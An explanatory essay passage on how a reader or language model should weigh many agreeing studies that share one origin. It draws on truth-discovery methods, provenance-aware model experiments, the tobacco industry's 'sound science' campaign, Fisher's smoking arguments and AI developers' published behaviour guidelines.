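Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about everyone. Two others copied from a bad source, with some changes, so a simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong. At first, their program estimates a 99% probability that copying occurred among the bad source and its copiers, and 87% between the two better sources, which also share several answers. After the first vote, the probability for the better sources falls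 to 18% because the answers they share now appear to be correct. The program ends with four correct employers, or all five when it also estimates each source's accuracy.

The method also worked on real data. Dong and colleagues ran it on an existing dataset of author lists from 877 online bookshops and compared the results for 100 books with the names on the covers.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
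|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting likely copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

To test the method against deliberate deception, a harder case, the researchers simulated 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added falsifiers who all gave the same false answer to one question. If the falsifiers copied all their other answers from one falsifier, even 1,000 of them failed. But four were enough if the one they copied was right about everything else and each of them copied only 80% of its answers. Falsifying five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers. The method protects fairly well against large-scale fabrication, but much less against a few reputable-looking sources that differ in most respects and share one purchased claim.

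### When agreement counts as reliability

Dong and colleagues' method belongs to a field called *truth discovery*, which estimates how reliable sources are when nobody knows the right answers. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these methods generally treat a source as reliable if it often gives answers they accept, and they accept answers that reliable sources support. They start with equal weights for all sources, pick the best-supported answers, adjust the weights and repeat until little changes.

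This method can select the correct answer even when most sources are wrong. In the survey's example, three sources list the birthplaces of six American and Indian politicians. Two list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, and one lists Hawaii. The source that lists Hawaii agrees with at least one other source on most of the remaining politicians, so the method gives it more weight and selects Hawaii. This works because the two sources that are wrong about Obama made different mistakes elsewhere.

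Coordinated papers don't differ in this way. Suppose a program gives each of the 43 papers on the supplement a weight equal to the share of support for its conclusion. The false claim starts with 40/43 of the support, or 93%. In the next round, the 40 weak papers have a combined weight of 40 × 0.93 = 37.2 and the three sound trials have 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, so the false claim's share rises to 99.4%. Each round makes the sponsor's papers appear more reliable, which increases the false claim's share again in the next round.

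Dong and colleagues saw the same failure in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers. Methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote. They warn that a program must allow for copying from the first round, because otherwise a heavily copied source can win the first vote, and its mistakes then look like correct answers. Comparisons with other questions could help with the supplement if independent evidence had settled those questions, but not if the sponsor's papers dominate them too.

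### Models that know the origins

A model that can tell when papers share an origin may still count them as independent. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 evidence about three treatments and asked which of two new papers came from an independent trial. It chose correctly in all ten attempts for each treatment. In separate requests, they added only the paper from the original trial and asked the model to assess the combined evidence. It marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts for each treatment.

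For two later treatments, the researchers added study identifiers and an instruction to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's mistakes fell from four in five attempts to none for each treatment, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. These are repeated answers about only a few treatments, so they don't provide a general error rate. Results for four smaller models were mixed, partly because many of their answers broke the required format. The instruction worked only because the researchers had already identified the trials.

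An AI agent that searches for evidence can waste time reading material from the same origin. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on networks of linked notes about invented claims. One observation could appear as a result, a conclusion and a table entry, each on its own path. An agent could make six moves before judging whether the evidence supported the claim, opposed it or was evenly balanced. The correct answer depended on how many separate origins supported each side. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

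| Version | Correct judgements | Moves that repeated an origin | Available origins reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin labels shown | 42.5% | 42.0% | 87.7% |
| Labels and an instruction to count origins | 42.1% | 41.7% | 86.9% |
| Repeated paths merged by a program | 83.3% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Trained to count and seek new origins | 87.1% | 4.2% | 80.5% |

Labels and instructions helped this small model little, but merging repeated paths nearly doubled its accuracy. Training slightly improved judgements, but the trained agent tended to stop early. This is risky with a literature like that on the supplement, because an agent that had read one weak paper and one sound trial would see balanced evidence and might stop before finding the other two trials.

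The results did not carry over well to real scientific claims. The trained agent was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the untrained one with labels, and merging paths was 13.3 points less accurate than the trained agent. Each of these tests had only one document to find, so none could show a benefit from counting separate studies. Both parts of the experiment relied on correct origin identifiers, and the part with invented claims also treated every origin as equally strong.

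Training can also teach a model how much to change its answer when it sees new evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on reports linked to the earlier reports they came from. The training penalized a model for changing its answer after a report that only repeated old evidence, and for changing it by the wrong amount after new evidence, using exact Bayesian answers as the target. The training against repeated tables described earlier had taught a model only not to change its answer when evidence was repeated.

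Compared with ordinary training on the same problems, this method reduced the error in responses to new evidence by 41% to 44% and the drift caused by eight successive repetitions by 89% to 91%. In Qwen3-4B, the average drift fell from about 1.01 to 0.09 in log-odds, so a model that started at 50% would move to 52% instead of 73%. The models still responded to reports that declared a new measurement, so they had not simply learned to ignore everything. But Huang and colleagues assumed that the links were correct, and a sponsor could defeat the method by describing every repetition as a new measurement.

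Sözdinler, Doksanbir and colleagues (2026), in *ProLiVis 2.0*, estimate origins from public records instead. Their program scores the evidence for reported interactions between proteins. One part of the score is

*t* = 1 − exp(−(*L* − 1)/1.2),

where *L* is the number of separate laboratories behind the papers. Five papers from one laboratory score 0, and five from five laboratories score 0.96. Another part rewards different kinds of experiment, because two experiments of the same kind can fail for the same reason. The other parts include how often scientists cite the papers and how recent they are.

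Of the 34,540 interactions recorded for the virus that causes COVID-19, 70% rest on a single publication. An ordinary diagram of the network would not show this. The program treats papers that share an institution as coming from the same laboratory. Sözdinler and colleagues acknowledge that this merges unrelated teams at a large university and splits a team that has moved. They chose the weights by judgement and have not yet tested the scores against an outside standard.

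The formula would give the three trials of the supplement an independence score of 0.81, and the 40 weak papers a score of 0 if they all came from one laboratory. If the sponsor had instead recruited authors at 20 universities to sign papers written in-house, those papers would score almost 1. Information about a paper's origin is only as reliable as the people who supply it. A program that checks ethics approvals, registries and payment records would be harder to fool than one that relies on the names printed on the papers.

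## Should a model discount a large body of agreeing studies?

Even a program with perfect information about where papers come from leaves open what a model should do with it. The argument for discounting runs as follows:

1. Evidence should count for a claim only to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.
2. Once a reader has counted one paper from an origin, further papers from that origin add little.
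3. A language model, with the search tools and databases around it, can tell well enough which papers share an origin.
4. A model should therefore give many agreeing papers from one origin little more weight than one of them.

The conclusion covers 40 papers on one dataset. It gives no reason to discount 40 papers from 40 laboratories.

### Objections to the premises

Counting papers assumes that every paper has the same likelihood ratio and that the papers are independent. A count is public and easy to check, whereas a study's likelihood ratio has to be estimated, and anyone who dislikes a result can pick a low one. But rough estimates are often enough. In the supplement example, the three sound trials have a combined ratio of 1/64, so the weak dataset would need a ratio above 64 to outweigh them. Few reviewers would accept that one poor dataset is stronger evidence than three good trials,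 even if they disagreed about the exact ratios.

The claim that later papers add little is too strong when they come from a laboratory that keeps recruiting new patients. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 real trials of 36 patients each. Chance gives each trial's estimate a standard error of 4 mmHg, and the laboratory's practices, such as using a badly calibrated monitor, add a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 mmHg. The correlation between the trials' errors is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so by the earlier formula the 40 trials are worth about 4.5 trials from separate laboratories, whereas 40 papers on a single dataset are worth only one. The claim holds if "little" depends on how much of the error the papers share, but a rule that always counts a laboratory once would discard real information.

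The most doubtful part of the argument is that models can find studies' shared origins, because the text sometimes doesn't reveal them and sponsors can hide them. But a model doesn't need to be perfect to do better than treating every paper as independent. How far it should trust its suspicion depends on how common coordination is, just as the share of false alarms among flagged cancer papers depends on how many papers come from paper mills. Where coordination is rare, a flag is a reason to look up the studies' registrations and funding before changing how much weight the studies get.

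### The "sound science" campaign

The tobacco industry funded its own research and also attacked good research by demanding higher standards. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency released a report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer and estimated that it killed about 3,000 American non-smokers a year. That year the cigarette maker Philip Morris and the public relations firm APCO launched The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The coalition campaigned against poor science in public policy generally, which made its criticism of the agency look less like a tobacco company's.

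Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reconstructed the campaign from the industry's internal documents. They also describe Philip Morris's efforts to promote "good epidemiology practices", including a rule for dismissing any result in which exposed people were less than twice as likely as unexposed people to fall ill. In 1997 Allan Hackshaw, Malcolm Law and Nicholas Wald pooled 37 studies and found that non-smokers who lived with a smoker were 24% more likely to get lung cancer (95% interval 13% to 36%). The proposed rule would have dismissed that result no matter how many studies agreed with it.

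A model that has learned to distrust weak literatures could automatically make the same dismissal, in the careful tone the companies wanted. But counting the evidence by origin gives a different answer in this dispute. The 37 studies came from many teams in several countries, while the industry-affiliated reviews that denied the hazard mostly shared a source of funding and added no new patients. A model can also avoid this mistake by setting its standard before it looks at the results and applying it to both sides. A company that wants its critics held to a threshold of 2 should have to show how much of its own evidence survives equally strict rules.

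This defence is incomplete, because a critic can accept counting by origin and still argue that the 37 studies share a weakness. None of them randomised anyone, so other differences between people who live with smokers and people who don't could distort all the results.

### Fisher and the early evidence on smoking

R. A. Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of randomised experiments, made the same argument about smoking itself in the 1950s. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients in London. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases, an odds ratio of about 14. Several other surveys had similar results, but Fisher thought the question was still open because nobody had assigned people to smoke.

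Fisher suggested that some genetic trait might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to lung cancer. In his data on German twins, about a quarter of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with about half of fraternal pairs, so genes did seem to influence smoking. He also emphasized an unexpected finding in Doll and Hill's survey, that the lung cancer patients reported inhaling slightly less often than the other patients.

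His logic was sound but incomplete. If a hidden trait distorts one survey, it distorts the next 20 surveys of the same design in the same direction, so the effective number of studies stays low. A model in 1958 that only discounted for shared errors might have told users that the link was unproven.

Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed in 1959 why that would have been a mistake. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A share *a* of smokers have the trait, and a smaller share *b* of non-smokers. Smokers then have

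(1 + *a*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *b*(*k* − 1))

times the risk of non-smokers. This is always less than *a*/*b*, however dangerous the trait is. To make smokers nine times as likely to get lung cancer, the trait must be more than nine times as common among them. If 15% of non-smokers had it, more than 135% of smokers would need to have it.

Other evidence was not open to Fisher's objection. Doll and Hill later followed British doctors who had described their smoking before they fell ill. Lung cancer had also become much more common within a few decades, too fast for a genetic change to explain. So the discount for a shared method should be only as large as the error the method could plausibly have produced. GRADE allows for this, since reviewers start observational studies at a low rating but can raise it when the effect is very large.

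Other explanations are harder to rule out for passive smoking, because a trait only slightly more than 1.24 times as common among people who live with smokers could in principle explain a 24% increase in risk. Scientists also had to rely on other evidence, such as tobacco carcinogens found in the bodies of non-smokers and the settled fact that the same smoke causes cancer in smokers. A model that considered only effect size or study design would miss this evidence.

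Fisher was also a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. That would be a reason to discount his word if he had reported an experiment that nobody else could examine, but he had published an argument, which Cornfield could check without trusting him. Counting by origin is a rule for testimony, and a model that used it to dismiss a sponsor's argument would skip the kind of check that settled the matter in Fisher's case.

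### When trusted institutions are wrong

A simpler policy would be to ignore the papers and repeat what official bodies conclude, which usually works but fails when those bodies are wrong. In February 1964, a month after the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, the American Medical Association accepted $10 million from six tobacco companies for research on smoking. It also opposed the warnings that the Federal Trade Commission was proposing for cigarette packs. Institutions can be wrong even when nobody is paying them. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air.

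An official verdict is evidence like any other, and agencies that rely on the same company's studies share an origin.

Even so, a language model is not a good judge of when to overrule an agency. Suppose the agency is right 95% of the time on such questions, and the model's own reading of the papers is right 80% of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the agency has about an 83% chance of being right (odds of 19 to 4). The agency may also have data that the model will never see, as the FDA did with the unpublished antidepressant trials. Supporters of ivermectin also complained of captured institutions, so a model needs specific evidence to go beyond general suspicion, such as a retracted trial in the agency's main review or an undisclosed payment. It should tell the user what that evidence is.

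### Four cases

Suppose 40 laboratories each run one small, honest study of a supplement with 36 patients. The supplement really lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, and nobody has run a larger trial. Each study alone is nearly useless, with a standard error of 4 mmHg. If the studies are independent, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.63 mmHg and a 95% interval about 2.5 mmHg wide. A model should conclude that the supplement probably causes a small fall in blood pressure, and should tell the user that the estimate comes from many separate teams but that none of them ran a large trial.

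Honest studies of this size should produce mixed results. About 31 of the 40 would find some fall in blood pressure, and only four or five would find a statistically significant one. If all 40 abstracts report a significant benefit, someone has probably withheld or invented results.

A paper mill's claim may happen to be true, but the mill would have written the same papers if it were false, so a model that gave the claim a 30% chance before reading them should still give it 30%. The model then fails to endorse a true claim, which looks bad in hindsight, but a model that believed paper mills would endorse their false claims too. The model should tell the user that the papers appear unreliable and that it has found no usable evidence either way. If a real trial later supports the claim, the model should give that trial full weight and not discount it because the mill's papers agree with it.

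A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and the usual risk-of-bias ratings did not explain the difference. This justifies a modest discount for well-run trials paid for by the manufacturer. Suppose a sponsored trial of a supplement is positive with probability 0.9 if the supplement works and 0.35 if it doesn't, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for an independent trial. Five positive sponsored trials are then about 112 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. The ratio for five independent trials would be 1,024, but 112 is still strong evidence.

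This assumes that the company ran five trials and published them all. If it ran 20 and published only five positive ones, a reader learns only that at least five of the 20 succeeded. That would almost certainly happen if the supplement worked, and 88% of the time if it didn't, so the ratio falls from 112 to about 1.1. A complete registry therefore matters far more here than who funded the trials. A model that has one should say that the supplement probably works, name the funder and mention whether anyone else has confirmed the result. Otherwise, it should say that it can't tell how many trials are missing.

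**Some questions have only weak studies.** This is common for rare diseases and cheap old remedies. Suppose three independent but poor studies each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which together multiply the odds that the treatment works by about 3.4. A reader who started at 50% reaches 77%, and one who started at 20% reaches 46%. The studies deserve some weight, but the answer depends heavily on what else the reader knows. A model might reasonably say that the treatment is plausible, that the few available studies lean in its favour and that nobody has tested it properly. Whether to try it depends on the risks and the alternatives.

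Users can easily mistake "there is no good evidence that the supplement works" for "there is good evidence that it doesn't". Discounting papers can only move a model back towards what it believed before reading them. If all 40 weak papers on the supplement were fabricated and nobody had run the three sound trials, a model that began at even odds should return to even odds and answer "unknown". The trials are its only reason to conclude that the supplement probably doesn't work, and they rule out a large benefit but not a very small one.

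### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public rules for how its GPT models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists among the aims honesty about what a model is uncertain of and strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) adds that the model should not adopt a viewpoint because it guesses that the user holds it. A shopkeeper who sells a supplement should therefore get the same account of its trials as anyone else.

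An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), asked models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to give more space to views with better evidence. On medical questions, it asked them to provide information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up, and a good answer explains the likely cause and mentions that there are others instead of announcing a diagnosis. A model can follow this rule and still say that the supplement doesn't work, because trials can test whether it lowers blood pressure on average. Whether a particular user should stop taking a prescribed drug is still a question for a doctor.

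*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which covers character and rules for Anthropic's Claude models, asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also asks Claude to say so plainly when the evidence is clear, and to avoid false balance.

The two companies' approaches would differ most when an official body is wrong. OpenAI's 2025 wording favours reliable sources, and in early 2020 a model following it might well have repeated the World Health Organization's statement. Anthropic's wording explicitly allows a model to disagree, which would have helped in that case but would do harm if the model overestimated its own judgement. A well-calibrated model would rarely disagree, for the reason given in the 19-to-4 calculation.

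Neither approach settles whether 40 papers from one dataset are better evidence than three independent trials, and a model could follow all of these principles and still judge the evidence by the number of papers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example with a large, one-sided literature would be a useful addition. The new Model Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a source of risk, but Mowshowitz discusses that category in terms of harmful instructions, and a paper can mislead without containing any instructions.

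Publishing a principle doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to Constantin. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI reported overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. These scores cover everything from illegal requests to writing quality, so they are weak evidence of how well a model weighs studies.

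### A verdict or a breakdown

A person with high blood pressure who asks about the supplement mostly wants to know whether it works. A long list of papers would make the answer hard to find, and a bare count would be worse. "40 studies for, 3 against" is accurate, but it would mislead many people because they often overlook that studies share a source.

A popular model that misjudges a literature gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor's mistake harms only that doctor's patients. If the model gives only a verdict, such as "yes, it lowers blood pressure," users can't see that the answer came from a single dataset or tell whether a later retraction should change their minds.

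The better answer gives a verdict first, then the few facts it depends on. For the supplement, it might be: "Probably not. Three independent trials found no clear effect. Forty papers report a benefit, but they all appear to use the same data." This gives an answer to readers who know nothing about the subject, and lets readers object if they know that the 40 papers had different patients. The model should stick to what it can support, such as a shared registration number or funder. Calling the papers a coordinated campaign would be a claim about motives, which the model will rarely have evidence for, and it could be unfair to honest authors.

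Such a breakdown is only useful if it is accurate, and in the experiment with disputed web passages, Llama usually misidentified the document that had influenced it most. A program should therefore build the list of origins from the retrieved papers and registries, instead of asking the model afterwards what it relied on. If the answer comes from training rather than retrieved papers, the model usually has no such list and should say that it can't trace its evidence.

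How firm the verdict should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the possible results from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −4 points. If *p* is the probability that the model's preferred answer is right, a confident answer is worth 5*p* − 4 on average and a hedged one 1.5*p* − 1. The model should then decline to choose below about 67%, hedge between there and about 86%, and answer firmly above that. The paper mill's claim has even odds of being right, so it gets "unknown". The three weak studies get a hedged "probably" from a reader who started at even odds, and "unknown" from one who started at 20%. The supplement, with three sound trials against it, gets a firm answer that it has no large effect.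 Mistakes about a dangerous drug would do more harm, so they should carry larger penalties, which would raise both thresholds.
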